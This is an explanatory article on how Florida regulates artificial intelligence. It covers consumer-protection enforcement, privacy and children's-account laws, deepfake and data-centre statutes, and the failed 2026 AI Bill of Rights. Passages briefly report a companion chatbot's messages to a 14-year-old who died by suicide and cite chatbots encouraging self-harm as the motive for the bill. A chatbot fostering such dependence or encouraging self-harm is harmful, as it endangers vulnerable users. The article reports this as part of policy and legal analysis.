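# Florida as a state regulator of artificial intelligence

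## Who can regulate AI in Florida, and what was reported in October 2026

Florida is one of the US states that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) while the country has no general federal AI law. PYMNTS's *Florida Takes Unlikely Lead Role in State Push to Regulate AI* (2026), a trade-press report of 30 October, described the state as an emerging, aggressive regulator of AI and the major technology platforms. It reported that the state was resisting Washington's lighter approach by suing companies, setting rules to protect children and proposing further safeguards. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (2026), published on 27 October, also placed Florida among the most aggressive states and said it had started early.

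The three tools differ in legal force. Child-protection requirements and proposed safeguards bind companies only once they become law, and the state's most ambitious package, the "AI Bill of Rights" that Governor Ron DeSantis began promoting in December 2025, never passed the state House of Representatives. A lawsuit starts as allegations, and the company has to change its conduct only if a judge orders it to or if it agrees to a settlement. How well "regulator" describes Florida therefore depends a good deal on which of these tools one counts.

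### Why a state can act when Congress has not

Each American state has a general power to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its residents, and does not need permission from Congress to use it. Congress can legislate only on subjects that the US Constitution assigns to it, such as commerce between the states. This includes AI, since companies sell the same models across the country, but states keep their power to regulate it until Congress acts. Congress had yet to enact comprehensive AI legislation in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). State legislators had already introduced more than 250 bills on AI by mid-2025.

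A state can lose its power to regulate AI through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so state law gives way where the two conflict. Sometimes Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a matter. In other cases, a court finds that nobody could obey both laws at once, that the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or that Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it leaves states no room. Preemption can also remove part of a state law and leave the rest in force.

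In 2021 the Florida legislature passed rules on how social media platforms may remove or demote their users' posts. A clause in the law, as published by the Florida Senate, allows enforcement only so far as it is consistent with federal law and with Section 230, the federal provision that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others.

*Mind the Gap*, a University of Miami law review article on Florida's AI bill, notes that executive orders cannot by themselves repeal state law, and that only Congress or litigation can displace it. President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws therefore did not repeal any Florida law, though it raised the prospect of federal challenges in court.

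### The governor, the legislature and the attorney general

Governor DeSantis, a Republican, could propose AI laws but could not enact them himself. Under Florida's constitution, the governor can sign or veto bills and call a special session, a short sitting of the legislature on named subjects outside its regular session. He cannot file bills or vote on them. Legislators introduced his AI proposals as House Bill 1395 and Senate Bill 482, which MultiState's *Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" Tackles Chatbots and Privacy* describes as incorporating many of his ideas.

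The legislature consists of a 120-member House and a 40-member Senate, and Republicans held the majority in both throughout the events of 2026. Both chambers must pass the same text before a bill goes to the governor, so either can stop a bill by voting it down or by leaving it off the calendar.

The attorney general, James Uthmeier in 2026, is the state's chief legal officer and heads its Department of Legal Affairs. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. The attorney general can investigate or sue a company under existing laws without a legislative vote, but cannot pass statutes. Uthmeier therefore needed legislation to create the new penalties he wanted for chatbot companies, and *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reported in September that he had announced he would push for it.

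The department also has a criminal arm, the Office of Statewide Prosecution. State attorneys, one in each of Florida's twenty judicial circuits, handle most prosecutions, while the statewide office handles crimes that cross circuit lines. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes the statewide office's focus as complex and often large-scale organised crime. The attorney general appoints its head for a four-year term from at least three nominees of a judicial nominating commission, and may remove that person early. The attorney general, an elected official, therefore has a large say over both civil and criminal cases against a company.

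The statewide prosecutor's power to bring criminal cases has two limits. Florida's constitution, as quoted by an appeals court in *King v. State*, confines the office to crimes that occur in or affect two or more judicial circuits. The legislature also limits the office to listed offences, which in the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) include murder, kidnapping, robbery, extortion, drug crimes, fraud and online child exploitation, as well as attempts and conspiracies to commit them.

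The clause of that statute most important for AI cases treats a listed crime as occurring in every circuit in the state if it was "facilitated by or connected to the use of the Internet". Because people generally reach chatbots over the internet, a murder in one town that would ordinarily be a matter for the local state attorney can, on this reading, come within the statewide office's jurisdiction if the killer consulted a chatbot. The clause determines only who may prosecute, not whether the company behind the chatbot also committed a crime.

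### Passing a new law and enforcing an old one

An AI statute lets a legislature decide in advance what companies must do, such as which users they must identify, what they must disclose, and what they owe parents. Companies then know their duties before anyone is hurt. But the bill needs a majority in both chambers, and a law that names AI is an obvious target for anyone in Washington who wants a single national rule.

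When a state enforces a general law instead, it relies on an old, broad duty and argues after the event that a new product breached it. Attorneys general in many states have done this. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) drew on an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which found that regulators were applying such laws particularly where companies overstate what their products can do or expose consumers to harm.

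Florida's main law of this kind is the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), which dates from 1973. Its central provision, section 501.204 in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), prohibits unfair methods of competition, unconscionable practices, and unfair or deceptive practices in any trade or commerce. The provision does not mention any technology. The act's definition of trade or commerce covers advertising, offering or distributing any good or service, "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise", and includes nonprofit activity. That wording looks broad enough to cover a chatbot that its maker gives away.

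The act does not define "unfair", so the courts have defined it. Under the usual test, a practice is unfair if it goes against established public policy and is also immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or seriously harmful to consumers. The law firm Carlton Fields traces this test to a 1985 Florida appeals court decision about an exterminator, in which the court took it from federal case law. The Florida Supreme Court adopted that court's wording in 2003, in *PNR v. Beacon Property Management*.

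An article from The Florida Bar calls this test obsolete, while acknowledging that Florida courts cite it more than any other. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, moved to a narrower standard in 1980, and a Florida appeals court applied that standard in 2014 in *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond*. Under it, the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it. FDUTPA gives some support for using the FTC's standard, because it requires courts to give "great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts interpreted the equivalent federal ban as of 1 July 2017.

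The choice of test could matter a lot in a case about AI. Suppose the state alleges that a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm. Under the older wording, its lawyers would point to Florida's policy of protecting children and to the seriousness of the harm. Under the FTC's standard, the company could also argue that the product greatly benefits its other users and that a parent could reasonably have kept the child away from it. Neither argument would necessarily succeed, but a court would have to weigh both.

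The test for deception is more settled. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to that consumer's detriment. Weiss and Czodli, in *A Confusing Split Over 'Reasonable Consumer' In Fla. Courts*, take this test from a federal appeals court's 2007 opinion in *Zlotnick v. Premier Sales Group*. They also point to disagreement over whether the judge or the jury decides what a reasonable consumer would have believed. Advertising a chatbot as safe for children could meet the test if it was not safe, and so could staying silent about a serious risk.

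Private plaintiffs must also prove a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages, under a Florida District Court of Appeal decision (2019) in a case against a car dealership. The state has an easier path if it only wants to stop the conduct. It can ask a court to enjoin anyone who has violated the act, is violating it or is "otherwise likely to violate" it. The last phrase lets the state go to court before anyone has lost money.

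Enforcement usually starts with an investigation. The attorney general's department acts when a violation affects more than one judicial circuit, as a violation by a statewide online service normally would. It also acts when the local state attorney leaves the case to it or does nothing for 90 days after a written complaint. The department can subpoena witnesses and documents if it has only "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred. A company that objects can ask a circuit court to narrow the subpoena or set it aside.

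If the state then sues, it can seek an injunction and damages on consumers' behalf. A judge may also freeze assets, place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities, or order a company to reorganise or dissolve. An injunction takes effect throughout Florida, but the act does not extend it beyond the state. Civil penalties are up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, or $15,000 where the victims are people aged 60 or over, people with certain disabilities, or members of military families. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. A thousand violations at the ordinary maximum would come to $10 million, a trivial sum for a leading AI company, but counting a violation for every Florida user could make the penalty ruinous.

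Florida's legislators often combine the two methods by writing a specific new duty and declaring any breach of it an unfair or deceptive trade practice, which lets the attorney general enforce it under FDUTPA. They did this for lawyers' advertisements in 2023 and for children's social media accounts in 2024, when they also raised the maximum penalty to $50,000 per violation. The attorney general can also make some specific rules without the legislature, because FDUTPA lets the department adopt regulations defining which practices break the act, as long as they don't conflict with the FTC's. Used alone, though, FDUTPA gives an AI company little guidance on what to build. The attorney general has to enforce it against one defendant at a time and convince a judge that wording from 1973 covers the product.

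### Why Florida's role surprised observers

Florida's lead, which PYMNTS called "unlikely", stood out because the state's governor, its attorney general and the majorities in both legislative chambers were Republican. Trump and Republicans in Congress wanted federal preemption to limit what states could do about AI. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that AI legislation was failing to advance in Republican-led states as the White House pressed for a national standard.

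When DeSantis announced his AI agenda in December 2025, he already opposed the administration's attempt to have Congress block state regulation, Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025) reported. He also derided the view that the right policy was to give large technology companies whatever they want. In September 2026, Trump posted online that he himself was the only "guardrail" needed, but DeSantis kept calling for controls around AI (Turner, 2026, *Trump says he’s the only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers*). Public opinion may have made his stance easier to hold. Hindustan Times presented Florida as both defying the president and voicing consumers' growing anxieties about AI.

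Florida's Republicans, however, were divided over the AI Bill of Rights. CBS News' *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" amid tech group's opposition* reported that the Senate's commerce committee backed the bill unanimously despite opposition from a technology industry group. The full Senate later passed it with votes from both parties. The bill stalled in the House, where the speaker, Danny Perez, said he would rather let federal regulators take the lead. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) interpreted the episode as exposing a divide within the party over whether states should regulate the industry at all. Perez could block a bill, but he had no say over lawsuits brought by Uthmeier, who sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026.

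## What Florida has enacted: deepfakes, children's data and accounts, and data centres

The AI Bill of Rights failed, but between 2023 and 2026 the Florida legislature passed several narrower laws that affect AI companies, their users, or their data centres. Only some of these laws mention AI. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a Florida chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes the state as having chosen targeted measures over one comprehensive AI law.

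### The Digital Bill of Rights and the Roku case

The oldest of these laws is the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, a data-privacy act that passed in 2023 and took effect in July 2024. It is separate from the similarly named AI Bill of Rights. The Digital Bill of Rights gives people in Florida the right to see, correct, delete and obtain copies of the personal data that a covered company holds about them. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and some profiling (automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict something about a person). Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that the profiling opt-out applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, in areas such as credit, insurance and employment.

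The act covers very few companies. A company must have more than $1 billion in global annual revenue and must also earn at least half its revenue from online advertising, run a smart speaker or voice-command service, or run an app store with at least 250,000 apps. Chambers gives Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon as examples. An AI company that earned billions from subscriptions could fall outside the act if it met none of the last three conditions.

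Only the attorney general's department can enforce the act. The enforcement clause, as published by the Florida Legislature, allows a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation. The penalty can triple, to $150,000, if the violation involves a known child or if the company ignores certain requests, such as a request to delete data. A company that wilfully disregards a consumer's age is treated as knowing it. Companies generally have 45 days to fix a violation and avoid enforcement, but not if they knowingly violated the act in relation to children. A related section on children's online spaces, published by the Florida Senate, sets the same $50,000 maximum, which can triple if the platform has actual knowledge that the child is under 18.

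The department received 1,496 complaints and inquiries in 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Florida Digital Bill of Rights Annual Enforcement Report* (2026). It closed 685 that fell outside the act and placed the other 811 under active review.

The department brought only one lawsuit under the act that year, against the television streaming company Roku. *Roku Alleged to Improperly Process Children's Data* (Hartsfield, Marmor and Saladrigas, 2025) notes that it was the first ever brought under the act. Uthmeier's Office of Parental Rights, which he had opened earlier in 2025, filed the complaint in Collier County. Bloomberg Government's *Florida Sues Roku Over Minors' Data, Voice Record Collection* (2025) dates the filing to 13 October.

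The state alleged that Roku collected and sold children's viewing habits, voice recordings and precise locations without properly informing families or getting parents' consent. Its complaint focused on Roku's partnerships with data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. According to the state, the brokers could link a household's Roku account to individual mobile phones and so follow children's movements. The state also sued under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier's Office of Parental Rights Files Enforcement Action* accused Roku of misrepresenting how well its privacy controls and opt-out tools worked.

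The two sides settled on 26 June 2026, as Regulatory Oversight's *Florida AG and Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Enforcement Action* (2026) reported. Roku paid no fine, and the settlement included no finding of wrongdoing. The company agreed to give parents more control over their children's streaming, which the Florida Attorney General estimated would cost $25 million in engineering work. Roku expected to introduce the changes nationwide within twelve months. An injunction under FDUTPA would have applied only in Florida, so the settlement may have had a wider geographic effect than a court victory could have. But the state did not have to prove its allegations, and the next company it sues can still contest what the act requires.

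Uthmeier has also sued Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Sues Roblox for Misrepresenting Platform's Safety* (2025) announced the suit on 11 December 2025. The suit alleges that Roblox deceived parents about safety and failed to protect children from graphic content and grooming by adults.

### Children's social media accounts

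In 2024 the legislature moved from regulating children's data to restricting their social media accounts. House Bill 3, *An act relating to online protections for minors* (Florida Legislature, 2024), requires platforms to refuse accounts to children under 14 and close any they already have. Children aged 14 and 15 need a parent's consent.

The limits apply only to platforms with certain features that legislators considered addictive. Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 501.1736* lists autoplay video and live-streaming among them, and excludes services used only for email or direct messages. The limits apply only if the platform also uses algorithms to select content for its users and a substantial share of its younger users spend hours a day on it. A chatbot with none of the listed features would fall outside the law, even if a child talked to it for hours a day.

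The attorney general's department can sue a platform for knowing or reckless violations and demand documents while it investigates. As with the privacy act, the maximum penalty is $50,000 per violation.

The same act requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is harmful to minors, a legal category that mainly means pornography. The site must offer visitors a standard method of proving their age or an anonymous one. Penalties can reach $50,000 per violation, and the text published by the Florida Senate also allows up to $10,000 in damages to a minor in some cases where a site fails to block access after a report. The rule also applies to AI-generated material.

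Technology trade groups challenged the account limits in federal court, arguing that they violate the right to free speech. In July 2025, industry challengers dropped a separate lawsuit against the age checks. Ungovr (2026), a legal reference site, listed the age-check rule as in force a year later. By late June 2026, the state was saying that TikTok did not comply with the account limits, according to a headline linked from Florida Phoenix's *Roku and state resolve complaint alleging the sale of children's data* (2026).

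### Labels on AI-generated political advertising

DeSantis signed House Bill 919, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to artificial intelligence use in political advertising* (2024), on 26 April 2024. It took effect that July and requires some political advertisements to carry a disclaimer stating that generative AI created all or part of them. The requirement applies if the AI-generated content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened and its creator intended to injure a candidate or to deceive voters about a ballot issue.

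The act requires the label to be in bold type of at least 12 points in print. In a video, the label must stay readable throughout and fill at least 4% of the picture's height. In audio, it must last at least three seconds.

The intent test narrows the law considerably. A campaign could use AI to show its own candidate rescuing children from a flood that never happened, and the video would not need the label unless the campaign also meant to injure an opponent. Even when a fake of an opponent is obvious, a prosecutor must still prove what its creator intended.

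Failing to include the label is a first-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in jail and a $1,000 fine. The offence applies to whoever the advertisement's other required disclaimers name as having paid for, sponsored or approved it. The company whose AI tool made the picture has no duty under the act. Anyone can also complain to the Florida Elections Commission, which must offer an expedited hearing. The commission sits within the attorney general's department but, according to a Florida Senate document, is not under the department's control.

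The law had led to at least one dispute by the 2026 election campaign. *Mike Beltran sues political group over doctored campaign image* (Axelbank, 2026) reported that Beltran, a former state representative, had sued a political committee in August, accusing it of forging an image of him and leaving out the AI disclosure. The act provides for criminal charges and complaints to the commission but does not itself create a right to sue, so he may have to rely partly on other law. Similar laws have had limited success across the country. In September, the Associated Press's *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) found that state laws had not stopped campaigns from running AI advertisements without disclosure.

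### Sexual deepfakes

Since 2022, Florida has prohibited people from maliciously sharing sexual deepfakes, which are realistic altered images or videos that show an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act that never took place. Two acts extended the prohibition in 2025, and legal summaries sometimes confuse them.

House Bill 757, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to sexual images* (2025), made it a crime to generate a sexual image of someone without their consent, or to solicit one, even if nobody shares it. It also covers possessing such an image with intent to share it maliciously. The Florida Senate (2025) lists its effective date as 1 October 2025. House Bill 1161, known as Brooke's Law, requires online platforms to remove such images. DeSantis signed it on 10 June 2025, and it took effect immediately.

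Both acts amended section 836.13 of the Florida Statutes, and each numbered its new provisions without accounting for the other. House Bill 757 put an exemption for internet providers in subsection 8, while the Florida Legislature's *Brooke's Law* (2025) put the removal duty in subsection 6. The combined text, the Florida Legislature's *Altered sexual depictions; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (2026), has the removal duty in subsection 8 and the exemption in subsection 9. A reader who looks up a subsection number from either bill may therefore find the wrong rule.

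Brooke's Law amends Florida's deepfake statute and treats a platform's failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice under FDUTPA. FSU College of Law's *HB 1161 (2025) "Brooke's Law" and Platform Accountability* also wrongly describes the act as an amendment to FDUTPA.

Generating, soliciting or maliciously sharing a sexual deepfake is a third-degree felony, punishable by up to five years in prison. Labelling the image as fake is not a defence. Victims can sue the person who made or maliciously shared the image for $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, and can seek an injunction. They cannot use this provision against someone who only solicited the image.

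Brooke's Law gave platforms that mainly host users' content, and sites that regularly publish non-consensual sexual deepfakes, until 31 December 2025 to set up a removal process. The person in the image, or an authorised representative, sends a signed written request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable if the image turns out to be lawful. Email services and internet access providers do not have to offer the process.

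The law is less clear about companies that make image generators. House Bill 757 defines "generate" to include offering or agreeing to make an image, which could cover a service that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs. But the statute exempts providers of interactive computer services, a broad category defined in federal law. The exemption could be read to cover almost any online AI tool, or only companies that carry or store other people's content, which would leave out a company whose model produces the image. Platforms also appear to remain open to penalties under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), since the exemption refers only to the penalties in the deepfake statute.

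A third act, which DeSantis signed on 3 March 2026, increased the penalties for sexual images of children. According to The Alligator's *A new Florida law makes the creation of AI-generated sexual material* (2026), creating or transmitting AI-generated child sexual abuse material became a second-degree felony at the start of July, and the maximum sentence rose from five years to fifteen. Prosecutors do not have to show that the image depicts a real child, and a Gainesville police detective told the newspaper that this makes charges easier to bring. Defendants may contest that part of the law, because in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images made without a real child.

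Police were already finding such material when the law took effect. On 8 July, sheriff's deputies in Alachua County arrested a man on suspicion of possessing child sexual abuse material. He faced additional charges after they found AI-generated files.

### Data centres

The most detailed of these laws, Senate Bill 484, concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Florida had more than 100 of them by 2026, according to Chambers, and residents of Polk County protested early that year. The bill passed the Senate by 31 votes to 6 and the House by 92 to 16. DeSantis signed it on 7 May 2026, as The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026) reported. Most of it took effect on 1 July.

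The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) begins with electricity prices. It applies to any "large load customer", meaning one that expects to draw at least 50 megawatts at its monthly peak at a single location, enough power for tens of thousands of homes. Companies that share a site count together, and a customer may not split its supply into smaller connections to stay below the threshold. Separate sites with the same owner do not count together, so a company could avoid the rules by building two 40-megawatt centres in different places.

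Electric utilities must write special tariffs for these large customers. A tariff sets the prices and terms on which a utility sells power, and it needs the Florida Public Service Commission's approval. The new tariffs must reasonably ensure that each customer pays the full cost of serving it, including new power lines and generating capacity.

If a utility builds a power station for a data centre that closes five years later, households and other businesses could be left paying for it. The act therefore allows the commission to approve minimum charges, financial guarantees, fees for leaving a contract early, and "take-or-pay" terms, under which a customer pays for the capacity it reserved whether or not it uses it. The commission does not have to use all of these. Utilities and data-centre companies can still argue over what counts as the cost of serving one customer, particularly if a new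 power line benefits others.

Utilities must also remain free to cut a large customer's supply to keep the grid stable or protect the public in an emergency. They may not knowingly supply a large customer that is headquartered in a "foreign country of concern", such as China, or controlled by the government of one.

Utilities had to file their tariffs by 1 October 2026, and the commission still has to decide whether each tariff meets the act's requirements. FSU College of Law notes that the commission lacks full power to set rates for city-owned utilities and rural electric cooperatives. How well the act protects other customers may therefore depend on which kind of utility serves a data centre.

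Large data centres also need a permit to use water, much of it for cooling. A regional water management district or the state's environmental department must refuse the permit if the use would harm the area's water resources or if local zoning rules or plans prohibit it. The agency must grant the permit if the company shows that the use is reasonable and beneficial, does not interfere with existing legal users, and is in the public interest.

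A large data centre must use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, if a suitable supply reaches the edge of its property and using it is practical and affordable. A company seeking 100,000 gallons a day or more must list all its water sources and uses and submit a conservation plan. Every permit for a large data centre requires a hearing.

Cities and counties keep their power over where data centres go through zoning and long-term land-use plans, and the state has not created an approval process that would override their decisions. The act also prevents a data centre from being classed as an electric substation, which local governments have less control over. These provisions took effect when DeSantis signed the bill.

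Companies planning to expand in Florida can ask economic development agencies to keep their plans confidential for up to 12 months, and most can then seek another 12 months. The act removes that extension for data centres. The final act does not restrict agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements, although FSU College of Law describes such a restriction.

The act sets no fines of its own and relies for enforcement on the need for approved tariffs and permits. It also orders an independent study, due by 1 July 2027, of how large data centres affect the economy, electricity, water and public health. WUSF (2026) reported that DeSantis called the act both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step". He questioned supporters' claims about jobs and complained that much of the power was going to "consumer-facing slop".

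### How much of this regulates AI itself

Florida's data-centre act regulates infrastructure and would apply equally to a building that hosted ordinary websites. The political advertising and deepfake laws regulate content, and their duties fall mainly on the people who make or share it and the platforms that host it. The Digital Bill of Rights regulates data, and House Bill 3 regulates accounts and access to websites.

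The privacy act's right to opt out of profiling comes closest to regulating AI systems, since it gives people some control over automated decisions about them, but it applies to only a handful of very large companies. The deepfake law might also cover some image generators if courts read its exemption narrowly. None of these laws requires a developer to test a model before releasing it or sets rules for how a chatbot should treat a child or someone in crisis. The AI Bill of Rights would have set rules for chatbots, including parental controls.

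Florida's statutes alone make it look less aggressive than PYMNTS described. After the 2026 regular session, FSU College of Law placed the state in a "middle ground" rather than among aggressive first movers, and considered it "comparatively permissive for innovation" next to states with broader AI transparency laws.

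## The AI Bill of Rights: what it would have required, December 2025 to March 2026

DeSantis announced the AI Bill of Rights on 4 December 2025 in The Villages, a large retirement community in central Florida. He warned that AI "could set off an age of darkness and deceit", as Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights* (2025) reported. He hoped AI would help cure cancer, as its supporters predict, but expected human nature to tempt people to misuse it. He argued that states had both a right and a responsibility to protect their residents.

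Megan Garcia spoke in support. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. She said it was too late for her son but not for millions of other children in the state.

DeSantis's proposal went further than the bill that followed. The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) included a ban on offering "licensed" therapy or mental health counselling through AI. The proposal would also have stopped insurers from denying a claim based solely on an AI system's decision, and let the state's insurance regulator inspect their models. Senate Bill 482 contained neither the therapy ban nor the insurance rules when the Senate passed it. The data-centre plans DeSantis announced the same day went into a separate bill,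 which became law.

Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed Senate Bill 482 on 22 December. Representative Alex Rizo, a Republican from Hialeah, filed an identical bill in the House, House Bill 1395. The Senate rewrote its bill in committee in February and amended it again on 4 March, the day it passed. The final version is the Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026).

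### The list of rights

The bill lists twelve "rights", such as the right to know whether one is communicating with a human or a machine, and the right of parents to supervise and limit their children's use of AI. *Mind the Gap* describes these rights as extending beyond traditional data privacy. But the list would have had little legal force of its own, because the bill says it does not create "new or independent rights or entitlements".

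For example, the bill listed a right to prevent a companion chatbot from playing a copyrighted character without the owner's written consent. No other clause required chatbot companies to respect that right, so the owner would still have had to rely on federal copyright law. The bill would have worked mainly through the duties it placed on companies and public bodies.

### A 15-year-old opens a chatbot account

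The bill's strictest duties concern minors, meaning anyone under 18, who use companion chatbots. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up an ongoing dialogue tailored to the user. The definition excludes chatbots used only for customer service or internal business purposes, some video-game and theme-park chatbots, simple voice assistants and AI teaching tools.

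A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to classify. It can remember past sessions and hold a long personal conversation, but its maker could argue that it does not ask unprompted emotional questions.

If a 15-year-old who had lived in Tampa for years tried to open an account with a company whose product clearly fit the definition, the company would have to refuse unless a parent or guardian consented. The bill does not say how the company should find out the user's age. The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *SB 482* (2026) pointed out this gap in January and suggested requiring government identification or another reliable method, using wording from a US Senate bill. The Florida Senate did not add that requirement.

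A teenager who entered a false date of birth might therefore get an account. If the company then treated the account as a minor's when targeting content or advertising, it would have to close the account for lack of consent, after giving the user 90 days to dispute the decision.

If a parent did consent, the company would have to let that parent:

- receive copies of all past and present conversations with the chatbot;
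- limit how long the teenager could use it each day, and on which days and at what times;
- switch off contact with other people on the platform; and
- receive a timely alert if the teenager expressed a wish or intention to harm themselves or someone else.

At the start of a conversation and at least hourly after that, the company would have to tell the teenager that the chatbot was not human and that it was time to take a break. It would also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing "material harmful to minors" or encouraging the conduct that such material depicts. Florida law defines that phrase in sexual terms, so this duty would not cover a conversation that encouraged suicide.

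The bill did not require a chatbot to change the subject or offer a crisis line when a teenager said they wanted to die, although the parent could receive an alert. This gap is surprising because a suicide featured so heavily in the case for the bill. The Florida Bar's lawyers noted that California and New York already required chatbot companies to refer such users to crisis services. A separate Florida proposal, House Bill 659, would have done the same.

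If the company failed to send the alert, the attorney general's department could subpoena its records, and anyone who hid or destroyed evidence to obstruct the investigation would risk a penalty of up to $5,000 a week. The department could choose to give the company 45 days to fix the violation, unless the company had knowingly or wilfully disregarded the user's age. If the company fixed the violation in that time to the department's satisfaction, the department could not sue over it.

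Otherwise, the department could sue over knowing or reckless violations under FDUTPA, the state's consumer-protection law, and seek up to $50,000 for each. A court could add punitive damages if the failure was part of a consistent pattern. The teenager could also claim up to $10,000, plus legal costs, in a lawsuit brought on their behalf within a year of discovering the violation. That claim would also require proof of a knowing or reckless violation. The bill left other legal claims open, so a family could still sue for more under general law.

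The company would have to close the account within five business days if the teenager asked, or ten if the parent did. It would also have to delete the teenager's personal information unless another law required it to keep the data.

Many of these provisions, including the deadlines, came from Florida's 2024 law on children's social media accounts. But the chatbot bill would have required parental consent for anyone under 18, not just 14- and 15-year-olds.

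### Disclosure, data and likeness

Adults would also have received hourly reminders that they were not talking to a person. This duty would have applied to anyone offering people in Florida a "bot," which the bill defined as an automated online application whose actions or posts come almost entirely from software. The reminder could be a pop-up, another prominent notice, or, on a device without a screen, a spoken message. The only exemption was for bots that employees use solely for a business's internal operations.

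An airline's customer-service chatbot would therefore have needed the notice even though it was not a companion chatbot. A bank's would have needed it too, because the bill set aside FDUTPA's usual exemptions for banks and insurers. Only the attorney general's department could have enforced the duty, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. The department would not have had to prove that the operator acted knowingly or recklessly, though it could again have offered 45 days to fix the problem.

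The bill would also have banned AI companies from selling or disclosing users' personal information, under the same enforcement rules. It made exceptions for data that could not reasonably be linked to an individual or their device, and for disclosures that federal law specifically authorised. A company relying on the first exception would have had to keep the data anonymous and require recipients by contract to do the same. The ban would not have stopped a company from using people's conversations itself, for example to train its next model.

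The data clause could have affected businesses far outside the AI industry. It defined an AI technology company to include any organisation that "implements" AI, and lacked the $1 billion revenue threshold that limits the Florida Digital Bill of Rights. It also made no exception for users who agreed to the disclosure. Read literally, it might have prevented an online shop that used AI to recommend products from giving a customer's address to a delivery firm. A court might well have read the clause more narrowly, but the bill did not define "personal information". The Florida Bar's lawyers had suggested borrowing a definition from existing law.

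The bill would have changed the law on likenesses less than DeSantis's announcement implied. Florida already bans the commercial use of a person's name, photograph or other likeness without consent. The bill would have added an explicit ban on publicly using a likeness created with generative AI for trade or advertising without consent. The person shown, or their heirs, could have sued for an injunction, damages and a reasonable royalty. If the person was a member of the armed forces, courts could have imposed an extra penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. News organisations could have used AI-generated likenesses in genuine reports if they clearly acknowledged doubts about the material's authenticity.

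### Government contracts and schools

The bill would have barred state and local government bodies from knowingly buying AI products from a company that was owned or controlled by the government of a "foreign country of concern", or that was based or incorporated in one. The Florida Senate staff's February *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under the Maduro regime, and Syria. From 1 July 2026, any company offering AI to a government body would have had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that it was not such a company.

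A 2023 law already restricted contracts that gave such companies access to personal identifying information. The bill would have restricted AI contracts with them even without that access. DeSantis had proposed banning government use of any Chinese-made AI tool, naming the developer DeepSeek. The bill restricted suppliers rather than tools, so an American company could apparently still have sold a Florida agency a product built on a Chinese model.

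The bill would also have barred schools from giving pupils access to AI teaching tools before sixth grade, when most are about 11, with exceptions for supervised use, disability support and help for pupils learning English. Schools would have had to tell parents about a tool before giving their child a login, and let the parents opt out. If they did, a public school would have had to offer the child another activity without penalising them.

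### The Senate vote and the case for the bill

The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on 4 March 2026, according to the official history in the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026). Two Senate committees had already approved it, 10 to 0 and 18 to 0.

Leek opened the final debate with a message that a chatbot had sent to a 14-year-old Orlando boy who was considering suicide, evidently Garcia's son. "Machines can't love," he told senators (Russon, 2026, *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out*). He argued that a machine is harmful in itself if it sustains a relationship that its user believes to be real, and that the harm is worse when the user is a child or a vulnerable adult. He proposed the comparatively modest remedy of parental consent and regular reminders, which he said would go a long way towards making the technology more transparent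 (Florida Senate, 2026, *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*).

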